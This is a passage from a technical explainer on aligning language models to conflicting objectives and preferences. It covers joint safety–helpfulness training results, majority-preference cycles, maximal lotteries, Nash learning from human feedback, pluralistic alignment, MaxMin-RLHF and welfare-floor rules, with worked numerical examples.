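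The models didn't learn to improve on both safety and helpfulness, even though every preferred response in the joint training data was better on both. Plaut averaged each response's safety and helpfulness scores and kept a pair of responses only if their averages differed by at least 2. Since each score runs from 0 to 3, the preferred response had to be at least 1 point better on each measure.

Yet changing only the instructions can improve both safety and helpfulness on the same tasks. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to stop if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Across 12 models, average safety rose by 0.40 points and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. Five of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved on both.

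Some of these results look too good. Claude 4 Sonnet stopped on 72% of the tasks, but its helpfulness score only fell from 1.05 to 1.03. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly stopped on tasks they would have handled badly. The way helpfulness was measured may also explain the small drop. Plaut, who also worked on this earlier paper, later found that ToolEmu's standard instructions base helpfulness scores largely on whether the agent completed the task safely. If the earlier paper used those instructions, an agent that acted dangerously already had a low helpfulness score, so stopping instead would not have lowered it much. Plaut removed the references to safety for the 2026 experiments.

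### Why the results differ

Different definitions of helpfulness probably explain some of the disagreement. Safe-completion training gives credit for useful alternatives, so a cautious response can score well on both objectives. Plaut's measure is mainly based on whether the agent completed the task. Joint gains become easier the more a helpfulness measure rewards caution. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because OpenAI's reviewers applied their own idea of helpfulness and still preferred the new models.

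Measuring safety and helpfulness on the same prompts also makes the test harder. Huang and colleagues' joint gains, and much of the gain in *SafeSearch*, required models to behave differently on different kinds of request, whereas Plaut's agents had to be safe and helpful in the same task. Yuan and colleagues also tested both on the same prompts but still found gains.

Training is another likely cause. Plaut had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs for joint training, depending on the judge, compared with 10,151 to 13,380 for each single objective. Three passes through the data instead of one only partly made up for this. Plaut's models also learned from a fixed set of responses, most of them from other models. In the OpenAI and *SafeSearch* experiments, reinforcement learning scored responses the model had just produced, so it could reward small improvements in the model's behaviour.

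Neither DPO nor small model size explains the failure on its own, because Huang and colleagues got a joint gain with DPO, and Zhan and colleagues got one with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, a small model may distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones and still lack the skill to find a safe way to do a complicated task.

Nobody has isolated these causes. A useful experiment would train the same models on ToolEmu with a reward for both objectives, using Plaut's measure of helpfulness, and compare reinforcement learning with DPO on equal amounts of data. So far, the evidence shows that both objectives can improve together in some settings, including on borderline prompts, but good examples in the training data don't guarantee this.

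### When every objective improves and some people lose

All these results use a single number for helpfulness, which can rise even if the model becomes less helpful to some people. Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of users, and each rates the starting model 60 out of 100 for helpfulness.

| Group | Share of users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 60% | 60 | 80 |
| Smaller group | 40% | 60 | 45 |
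| Average | | 60 | 66 |

The new average is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 = 66. If harmlessness also rises, the change is a Pareto improvement across objectives but not across people, because the smaller group's rating is 15 points lower. The average would still be higher than before as long as that group's rating stayed above 30.

Safe-completion training gives a realistic example. A licensed pyrotechnician could get the firing-circuit figures from o3, whereas GPT-5 declined to give them and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. GPT-5 is therefore less useful to the pyrotechnician, although the danger to other people may justify the change and many users may find the new responses more helpful.

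Win rates can hide losses in the same way. Reviewers found o3 more helpful than GPT-5 in 32% of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons. Those comparisons might come mostly from one group, but the paper doesn't report results by group.

Requiring that no individual lose anything would block almost any change to a widely used model, since somebody will prefer the old answer to something. It's more practical to test for losses among groups and decide in advance how large a loss must be to need justification. Some losses are easy to justify, such as a fraudster getting less help with fraud. The test should also cover people who never use the model but could be harmed by what it helps others do, since they benefit from harmlessness but won't be included in a survey of users.

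### A test protocol

Before claiming that every objective has improved, a developer should do the following.

1. **Name the baselines.** Compare the new model with the starting model, the model currently in use, and models trained on each objective alone. The first two comparisons show whether users would be better off, and the last shows how much of each objective joint training gave up. Adding the best existing joint method shows whether the new one has moved the front.

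2. **Measure each objective separately on the same prompts.** The prompts should include ordinary, harmful and borderline requests, with results for each type. Helpfulness scores should cover every response, including unsafe ones. The developer should also count how often a response improves on every measure at once. Ba and colleagues call this the joint domination rate. Their image generator beat the original on one reward for 56% of prompts and on another for 85%, but on both for only 48%. That is what one would expect if the two gains were unrelated, since 0.56 × 0.85 ≈ 0.48.

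3. **Use judges that played no part in training.** In their 2022 project, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model's scores and tested it with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Plaut similarly used two AI judges and tested each model with the one that hadn't supplied its training data. People should check a sample as well, because two AI judges can share the same mistakes.

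4. **Report every objective for every group.** The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results and include those most likely to lose. Each group should judge the same prompts.

5. **Give error bars and a limit on acceptable losses.** Plaut trained each configuration with three random seeds and calculated uncertainty across test tasks, judges and seeds. Group results need larger samples than an overall average does. If 400 people each make one comparison, the margin of error on the overall win rate is about 5 percentage points, but for a group of 20 people within that sample it is about 22. A drop that isn't statistically significant in such a small group doesn't show that the group is no worse off. To support that claim, the whole margin of error has to lie above the largest loss the developer is willing to accept. For a win rate near 50% and a limit of 2 points, that takes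 about 2,400 comparisons per group.

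## Handling majorities that run in a circle

In the painkiller votes so far, one answer has always beaten both of the others. Now suppose the developer shows the full answer F, the partial answer P and the refusal R to a different set of 100 raters:

- 40 raters rank F over P over R.
- 35 raters rank P over R over F.
- 25 raters rank R over F over P.

| Pair | Who prefers the first response | Count |
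|---|---|---|
| F against P | The 40 and the 25 | F wins 65–35 |
| P against R | The 40 and the 35 | P wins 75–25 |
| R against F | The 35 and the 25 | R wins 60–40 |

Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle. Whichever answer the developer picks, there is another that at least 60 raters prefer.

The cycle depends on the 25 raters who put the refusal first and the partial answer last. They might think a pharmacist should handle the question, and that a partial answer is worst because it reassures users without telling them where the danger starts. If they ranked P above F, all 100 rankings would be single-peaked along the line from refusal to full answer. P would then beat F 60–40 and R 75–25.

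No reward model can represent the cycle. F would need a higher score than P, P than R, and R than F, so F's score would have to be higher than itself. A larger network or a different formula for turning scores into probabilities wouldn't help. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when no pair is tied, a set of scores can match every majority if and only if the votes contain no cycle. Any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, so a developer only needs to check triples.

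A Bradley–Terry fit still returns scores, which rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores of 0.55 for P, 0.525 for F and 0.425 for R. The fitted model predicts that 52% of raters prefer P to F, although only 35% do. P's fitted score is 0.07 higher than F's, but reinforcement learning can magnify this small gap. If the answers start out equally likely, the trained policy gives P 65% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.9% of the time when β is 0.01.

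With majority labels, each of the three answers wins one comparison and loses one, so they all get the same score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that random variation in training would probably leave one answer slightly ahead, and the policy would then favour it for no good reason.

### Cycles between objectives

Objectives can form a cycle even if everyone agrees on every score. Suppose three responses have these scores:

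| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

B beats A on harmlessness and honesty, C beats B on helpfulness and honesty, and A beats C on helpfulness and harmlessness. If these were three versions of a model, a developer who always switched to the version that was better on most objectives could go from A to B to C and back to A.

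Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study this problem in AI systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts or answers. They note that a majority rule across categories can loop forever even when every score is exact. A rule that accepts a revision only if it raises the average score avoids this, because the average never returns to an earlier value. A, B and C all average 0.6, so under that rule the developer would keep whichever version came first.

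Real scores are estimates, so test noise could make each version look better than the last. Hamm and Zhang therefore require the average to rise by more than the likely error. With three objectives, 400 pass-or-fail test items for each, and a 5% chance of error per decision, the required gain is about 0.08.

### How often majorities cycle

The simplest benchmark is three voters who each pick a ranking of three options at random. There are six possible rankings, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only if each voter holds a different one of the three rankings from the painkiller example, or a different one of their three reverses. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. With a very large number of random voters, the chance is about 8.8%.

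A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. If 30 responses form ten separate groups of three, and each group has a 5.6% chance of a cycle, the chance that at least one group has a cycle is 44%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves more generally that, with three or more raters, the chance of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This chance approaches certainty as n grows. Because a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, cycles seem unavoidable.

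However, the theorem assumes that raters draw their rankings at random. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, better responses tend to rank higher, but the gap between the best and worst stays within fixed limits however many responses there are. The population's vote shares in this second version fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so if the developer could ask everyone, a better response would always beat a worse one and there would be no cycles. The cycles appear because a limited number of raters give partly random rankings.

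A cycle also matters less if it doesn't include the best response. The same paper gives an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with 51–53% of the vote. The fourth is the majority winner, so the developer can choose it. The paper also proves that a majority winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but this result relies on the same assumptions about random rankings.

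Real preferences seem to cycle less often than random ones. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated graphic designs, such as posters and logos, by nine criteria. Five designers ranked four images per prompt on each criterion, for 80 prompts. The researchers compared the results with random rankings and with repeated samples of five people and four items from three older datasets.

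| Data | Panels with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| TASTE, lowest to highest criterion | 6.2–15.0% |
| Sushi preferences | 10.7% |
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| AI-generated images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |

The random rate is higher than 5.6% because four items contain four different triples, any of which can form a cycle. All nine TASTE criteria had cycle rates below the random rate, four of them significantly. Together they produced 84 cycles in 720 prompts, compared with about 152 expected by chance. Even the observed rates may overstate how often majority preferences would cycle in a whole population, because five people can produce a cycle by luck.

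Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order and do not form factions. A weak common order is plausible, but a low cycle rate rules out only some kinds of faction. Three groups with rotated rankings, as in the painkiller example, produce cycles, but two groups with opposite rankings don't, because the larger group wins every comparison. If four designers agreed completely and the fifth had the opposite ranking, there would be no cycles, and the average rank correlation between designers would be 0.2, within the 0.10–0.22 range that TASTE found. So although a high cycle rate can reveal factions, a low one doesn't show that a minority is content.

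None of these datasets contains chatbot responses. The Habermas Machine rankings described earlier have the same format of five people and four items, so a developer could count the cycles and compare the result with the 21.1% expected by chance.

Cycles across criteria are easier to find. Gordienko and colleagues treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters and searched a benchmark for sets of three language models that formed a cycle. They found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They also found that most majority rankings were consistent, which is compatible with this result because a single cycle is enough for a subject to count towards the 51.

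Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built cycles from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, using criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50–63% of the comparisons correctly, while a model designed to represent cycles predicted all of them. A single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model could not have done much better than 67%. Because the cycles were built on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

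Neither result is evidence that raters' preferences cycle. Suppose every rater gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and the other two objectives in the table above 0.3 each. They would all rank A over C over B. The cycle would appear in the training data only if a developer pooled separate judgments on each objective.

A developer should also check a cycle's weakest majority before treating the cycle as real. With 100 raters, R's 60–40 win over F has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The wider population might narrowly prefer F, which would make F the majority winner and eliminate the cycle.

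### A lottery that no response beats

If the cycle is real, one option is to choose a response at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no single response or other lottery would beat it on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

To compute one, take the margin of each majority. F beats P by 30 votes, P beats R by 50, and R beats F by 20. Let f, p and r be the probabilities of the three answers. The lottery's expected margin is

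- against F: 20r − 30p
- against P: 30f − 50r
- against R: 50p − 20f

None of these margins can be negative, or the opposing answer would beat the lottery. In a three-way cycle, that requires all of them to be zero. The solution is f = 50%, p = 20% and r = 30%. Against P, for example, the lottery on average gains 0.5 × 30 = 15 votes from drawing F and loses 0.3 × 50 = 15 from drawing R.

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. F gets the largest share because R, the only answer that beats F, loses to P by the widest margin. P is the Borda winner but gets the smallest share. With more than three answers, finding the probabilities requires linear programming, a standard method that handles large problems efficiently.

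*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends this rule for language models. One reason is that Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved it is the only randomized rule that satisfies certain counterparts of Arrow's conditions. The rule also needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect.

If there is a majority winner, the lottery gives that response 100% of the probability, so not every group gets a share of the answers. In the 51–49 vote, the lottery would always choose F, even though 49 raters ranked it last.

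Small changes in the vote can therefore cause large changes in the lottery. Suppose nine of the 35 raters who rank P over R over F move F above R. R still beats F, by 51–49, and the lottery gives F 61%, P 2% and R 37%. If two more raters do the same, F wins 51–49 and its probability rises to 100%, so the 37% of users who would have received a refusal no longer do.

### Nash learning from human feedback

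A developer can't list every possible response and solve for the lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, trains a policy towards the same solution. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

The method replaces the reward model with a preference model. This takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. The policy then plays a game against another policy. Each produces a response, and the preference model estimates which one people would prefer. The aim is

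maximum over π of the minimum over π′ of Pr(π preferred to π′)

where π is the policy in training and π′ is its strongest opponent. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a single prompt with a fixed set of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is exactly the maximal lottery. In practice, the policy usually competes against versions of itself.

The painkiller example shows how this differs from ordinary RLHF. If the opponent gives each answer a third of the time, P has the best average margin, so the first update favours P, as Borda's rule would. Once the opponent mostly answers P, F becomes the better reply, and once F is common, R does better. The policy can keep circling, although its average over time approaches the lottery. Penalizing both players for moving away from the starting model gives the game a single equilibrium, but one that depends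 partly on that model.

An ordinary preference model needs 4,950 evaluations to compare every pair among 100 responses, while a reward model needs only 100 to score them. The preference model's output may also depend on which response comes first. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested on the UltraFeedback cycles avoids both problems. It converts each response into a list of numbers once, then calculates preferences from those lists. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle and beats any response less than half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced points form a cycle.

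It isn't clear that representing cycles produces better chatbots. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with their preference model and, for comparison, with a Bradley–Terry model, using two sizes of each and two training methods. After three rounds, the policies trained with their model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But those policies also wrote longer responses, and their length-corrected win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

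A related experiment found a small benefit from using maximal lotteries to choose which language model should answer a prompt. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict a maximal lottery over ten models for each prompt. They measured exploitability, the largest average margin by which an opponent could beat the system's choices. In the painkiller example, always answering P has an exploitability of 0.30 because F beats it 65–35, while the maximal lottery has an exploitability of zero.

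On RouterBench, a dataset for this task, the new system's exploitability was 0.380, compared with 0.395 for a method based on Borda scores. That difference is tiny compared with how far both methods were from zero. Ma and colleagues write that their system beat every rival head to head, but their results table shows one Bradley–Terry method ahead of it by 0.014. The improvement was clearer in a driving simulation, where exploitability fell from 0.099 to 0.066.

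### How much average value each rule can lose

Even without a cycle, votes don't fully show how much people value each response. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value can be lost because of this missing information. Distortion is the best average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value a given method achieves, in the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and 5 means it can achieve as little as a fifth of it.

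Gölz and colleagues assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1. The chance that someone prefers x to y is σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's value and η measures how reliably choices follow values. If η is 10, a person chooses the response they value more 73% of the time when the values differ by 0.1, and almost always when they differ by 1. The bounds assume an unlimited number of comparisons and, at first, no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model.

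| Method | Distortion when η is large |
|---|---|
| Any method that gets one comparison from each rater | At least about η/2 |
| Maximal lottery | About η/2 |
| Borda winner | At least about η, and at most a multiple of η² |

The college-admissions chatbot shows where the first bound comes from. Suppose η is 10. Of the students, 10% value a reply that mentions the grant at 1 and a reply that doesn't at 0. The other 90% value the reply without the grant at 0.025 and the reply with it at 0. Nearly all of the first group vote for the grant reply, but so do about 44% of the second group, because they barely care and choose almost at random. The grant reply loses with 49.4% of the vote. Its average value is 0.1, compared with 0.0225 for the winner, so choosing by vote loses more than three-quarters of the possible value.

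The maximal lottery follows the majority and makes this mistake too. Borda's rule does the same when there are only two responses. Its worse bound comes from populations with more than two responses.

The gap widens when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Nash learning keeps its bound of about η/2, measured against the best policy within the same limit. RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with η, and Gölz and colleagues found no upper bound if the two responses in each comparison aren't drawn independently. However, these are worst cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found that RLHF can come close to the best average value when the training responses resemble the starting model's outputs.

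### Random answers or a fixed compromise

Random answers suit some questions better than others. If raters form a cycle over three styles of poem, giving different users different styles does little harm and adds variety. With a lottery on the painkiller question, the system would give one user the dangerous dose and refuse another who asked in the same words, only by chance.

The lottery wouldn't do much for safety either. Someone who wants the full answer can keep asking, with a 75% chance of getting it within two attempts and a 97% chance within five. Meanwhile, 30% of people who ask only once would get a refusal, and some of them would be worried parents. The developer could make a single draw and give everyone the same answer, but what all users see would then depend on luck.

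A policy trained with ordinary RLHF can also give different answers to the same question. With β at 0.1, the policy trained on these votes gives F about a third of the time. The objection to random safety decisions applies to any policy that has a substantial probability of giving a dangerous answer and a substantial probability of refusing. If the developer decides that F is too dangerous to give at all, the cycle disappears, because P beats R 75–25.

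If all three answers are safe enough, the developer can choose P, the Borda winner. The table shows how many of the 100 raters would get their first, second or last choice.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Always P | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Always R | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Maximal lottery, on average | 34.5 | 31 | 34.5 |

Always giving P satisfies slightly more first choices than the lottery and leaves far fewer people with their last choice. It also treats everyone alike and works with an ordinary reward model. A lottery can never have a higher average value than the best single response, because its value is a weighted average of the values of the responses in it. It does offer some protection against choosing badly when the developer doesn't know how much people care.

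Of the raters, 65 prefer F to P, which counts against choosing P. A different rule would overturn only the smallest majority, R's 60–40 win over F, and rank F first, P second and R third. Near-duplicate responses can also change the Borda winner, so the developer should check that P still wins when the set of candidates changes.

As in the 51–49 vote, the choice between P and F depends on how much people value their second choice. Suppose everyone values a first choice at 1, a last choice at 0 and a second choice at v. P's total value is 35 + 40v and F's is 40 + 25v, so P is better when v is more than a third. To estimate v, the developer can ask the 40 raters who put P second whether they would be nearly as happy with P as with F, or would find it little better than a refusal.

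## Serving groups that want different answers

Every method so far produces one policy for all users. If raters disagree because their values differ, a developer may not have to choose one set of values, since the system can give different users different answers to the same question.

Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of users and group 2 the other 20%. Each group rates two responses, X and Y, out of 10.

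| What users receive | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Y for everyone | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| X or Y at random, 80% and 20% of the time | 8.4 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| X for group 1, Y for group 2 | 9 | 5 | 8.2 |

Of the two single responses, X has the higher average rating. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group would choose Y, because its lowest rating is 5 instead of 1. Giving each group its own answer is a Pareto improvement on either single response, because group 2 gains 4 points compared with X for everyone, group 1 gains 3 points compared with Y for everyone, and nobody loses in either case.

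Choosing answers at random, in proportion to each group's share of the population, doesn't have this advantage. Group 2 is a fifth of the population, so its members get their preferred answer only a fifth of the time.

Giving each group its own answer also requires less information, because the developer only needs to know which response each group prefers. Protecting the worst-off group requires comparing the groups' ratings with each other.

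### Harm to other people

Separate answers work in this example because each rating depends only on what that user receives. That is usually true of helpfulness, but harm often falls on people who never see the answer. Suppose X explains how to read a partner's messages in secret, and Y explains how to talk to a partner about mistrust. Let L be the average loss to the partner each time the system gives X, on the same scale as the ratings. Since 80% of users receive X, separate answers are worth 8.2 − 0.8L on average. If L is more than 3, giving everyone Y is better. Even if L is smaller, switching from Y for everyone to separate answers is no longer a Pareto improvement, because some partners are worse off.

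Personal settings can't resolve this kind of conflict. In the painkiller example, the 49 raters who rank the full answer last are worried about misuse. A setting that hides the dangerous dose from them but shows it to the other 51 doesn't address that worry. The developer still needs the shared limit on harm described earlier.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the name for proposals that AI systems should reflect several legitimate views instead of one averaged view. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds:

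- *Overton pluralism.* The model presents all the reasonable answers, as a list or in one combined response. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- *Steerable pluralism.* The model faithfully adopts a perspective that somebody specifies, such as a school of thought or a culture.
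- *Distributional pluralism.* The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the scheme with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response might cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model told to prioritize people with limited mobility would answer from that standpoint. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three positions, a distributional model would give the positions at those rates.

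Ordinary alignment training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion and personality surveys with people's answers, before and after that training, and found that the distance between them grew in 23 of 24 comparisons. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and American respondents, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. These are old models, but the result fits the earlier calculation in which reinforcement learning turned a 51–49 vote into a near-certain answer.

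Training can also bring a model's answers closer to the public's. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to match the shares of Americans who chose each answer to survey questions. The original model's answers were an average distance of 0.22 from the public's, and after training the distance on unseen questions was 0.13. The improvement carried over only to topics related to the training topics. A version trained to match answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively, so developers should be wary of training a general assistant this way.

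Modular Pluralism, an earlier system for Overton pluralism, gathers text from several models, each representing a community, and has another model summarize it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views.

### Training for the worst-off group

If everyone must get the same policy, the developer can still choose whose interests it should protect. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy to maximize the reward of whichever group currently has the least. The aim is

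maximum over π of the minimum over u of [average of r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is the reward model for group u. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance, only which comparisons came from the same rater:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices. If one model gave a rater's two choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.56. If another gave them 0.4 and 0.6, the product is 0.24, and the rater joins the group with 0.56.
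3. The developer refits each reward model on its own raters' comparisons, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. During reinforcement learning, the developer estimates each group's average reward under the current policy and makes the next update in favour of the group with the lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on a pooled reward model falls short of a group's own best policy. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. They call this an impossibility result for single-reward training, but their own method also produces a single policy, and no single policy can be best for two groups that want different things.

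Their larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. For one pair of groups, they trained a pooled reward model on different mixtures of raters and checked how well it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of group A to group B | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
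| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of only 2:1, the reward model was no better than chance for the smaller group. The researchers then trained policies for three pairs of groups. Policies from reward models trained on pooled 10:1 data beat the starting model 45–46% of the time by the smaller group's preferences. MaxMin policies did so 56–60% of the time, and they also beat the starting model by the other group's preferences.

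MaxMin's reward models seem to have been trained on evenly balanced data, so a pooled model with a 1:1 ratio is a fairer comparison. That model won 52–54% of the time for the same groups, leaving MaxMin ahead by 2 to 8 points. With about 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of around 14 points. The method also sorted every simulated rater into the right group within four rounds, but real people rarely fall into such clear groups. *MPO* (2025) also cites unstable training and the computation needed to fit several reward models as practical drawbacks.

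Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer has to choose a reference point before identifying the group with the lowest reward. One option is to set each group's average score under the starting model to zero, so the method protects whichever group has gained least.

Even on a common scale, the rule has the same drawback as taking the minimum across objectives. It would choose Y over a third response that gave group 1 a 9 and group 2 a 4.9. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of averages that lies between the two extremes:

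W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

In this formula, u is a person's rating, and a larger α gives more weight to low ratings. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. When α is 1, W is the geometric mean, and X and Y almost tie at 5.80 and 5.79. When α is 2, Y scores 5.77 and X scores 3.46. A developer who reports the result for several values of α shows readers how much concern for group 2 it takes to change the choice between X and Y.

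### Comparing welfare rules on real preferences

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compare several rules by their effect on each person. They assume that a person's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and they measure welfare relative to choosing between two responses by coin flip. A negative number means the person would have been better off with the coin flip.

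Suppose half of all requests offer a choice between a detailed and a brief reply, and the other half between a warm and a plain one. Ana values detail at 3 and warmth at −2, while Ben values them at −1 and 2. A model that always picks the detailed reply delivers 0.25 more units of detail per request than one that picks at random, because on half of the requests it picks that reply every time instead of half the time.

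| Model's behaviour | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always detailed, warm half the time | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always detailed, always warm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two models have the same average, but one of them leaves Ben worse off than a coin flip would. Because a single model answers many kinds of request, it can follow Ben's preference on warmth to make up for going against his preference on detail.

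Wojtowicz and colleagues call the vector of extra features that a model delivers its impact:

ψ = average of a × (q − ½)

where a is the difference in features between the two responses and q is the chance that the model picks the first. A person's welfare is the sum of each feature's impact times the value that person places on it. This makes the problem much easier to solve, since "nobody's welfare may fall below zero" becomes a set of linear constraints. Standard software can then find the model with the highest average welfare that meets them. The solution is the same as maximizing a weighted average with extra weight on the people whose floor would otherwise be broken. If the developer raises the floor as far as it will go, the result protects the worst-off person and picks the best average among the models that do so equally well.

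The researchers applied these rules to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described earlier. Both the rule that maximizes average welfare and pooled RLHF left some of these raters worse off than a coin flip would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

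They also tested random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person and so gives no one a reason to lie. Its average welfare fell short of the best possible by 15.7% on kidney allocation, 26.0% on chatbot responses, 31.0% on food donations and 41.8% on trolley problems. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. But when choices were nearly deterministic, it spread welfare more evenly than either pooled RLHF or the rule that maximizes average welfare.

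The paper proves that pooled RLHF has the same expected effect as picking a random rater for each request and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes the model picks each response as often as the reward model predicts raters would. A model trained by reinforcement learning with a small β would pick the leading response more often than that.

All these welfare figures are estimates from past choices, since nobody used the resulting models. The researchers summarized chatbot responses with 15 features, which predicted 74.5% of a rater's held-out choices. For the trolley problems, the figure was 60.1%, not far above chance. Some of the people who seem hard to protect without making others much worse off may have preferences that the model estimated badly. Setting welfare floors for groups, which the method also allows, would reduce that risk.

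### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement by training a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. The calibration error is

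average over pairs of (p̂ − p)²

where p is the share of raters and p̂ is the total weight of the models.

Two reward models are enough to reproduce all three vote shares from the original painkiller votes exactly. One has a weight of 0.51 and ranks F over P over R, and the other has a weight of 0.49 and ranks P over R over F. The single Bradley–Terry model missed each share by 18 percentage points. Three reward models with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 can also reproduce the majority cycle, although each has a consistent ranking.

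An ensemble doesn't need a model for every rater. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people. If a share p of raters prefers the first response in a pair, the ensemble's estimate of p would have an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, that error would be at most 0.01, so the estimate would typically be off by no more than about 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this form, but also that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard.

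Their practical method adds one model at a time. The first learns from the raters' vote shares, and each later model learns from the errors that remain. If 60% of raters prefer A and the first model picks A, the ensemble's share for A is too high by 0.4, so training pushes the next model towards B. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights. The developer doesn't need to know who made each comparison, but several people have to judge each pair.

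On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single model that always picks one side could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six models. This benchmark is easy to beat on divided pairs. If raters split 60–40, such a model has an error of 0.16 even when it picks the majority's side, while a Bradley–Terry model that predicts a 60% chance would have none. The ensemble's advantage is that each member has a definite ranking, so a developer can train a separate policy on each. Halpern and colleagues ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts with the members and found that their rankings differed, but didn't train the policies or ask people whether they liked the results.

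The members of an ensemble may not correspond to any real group. If half of the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. A calibrated ensemble can't distinguish these populations, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of raters in the second. Fixing this would require asking raters to choose among three or more responses.

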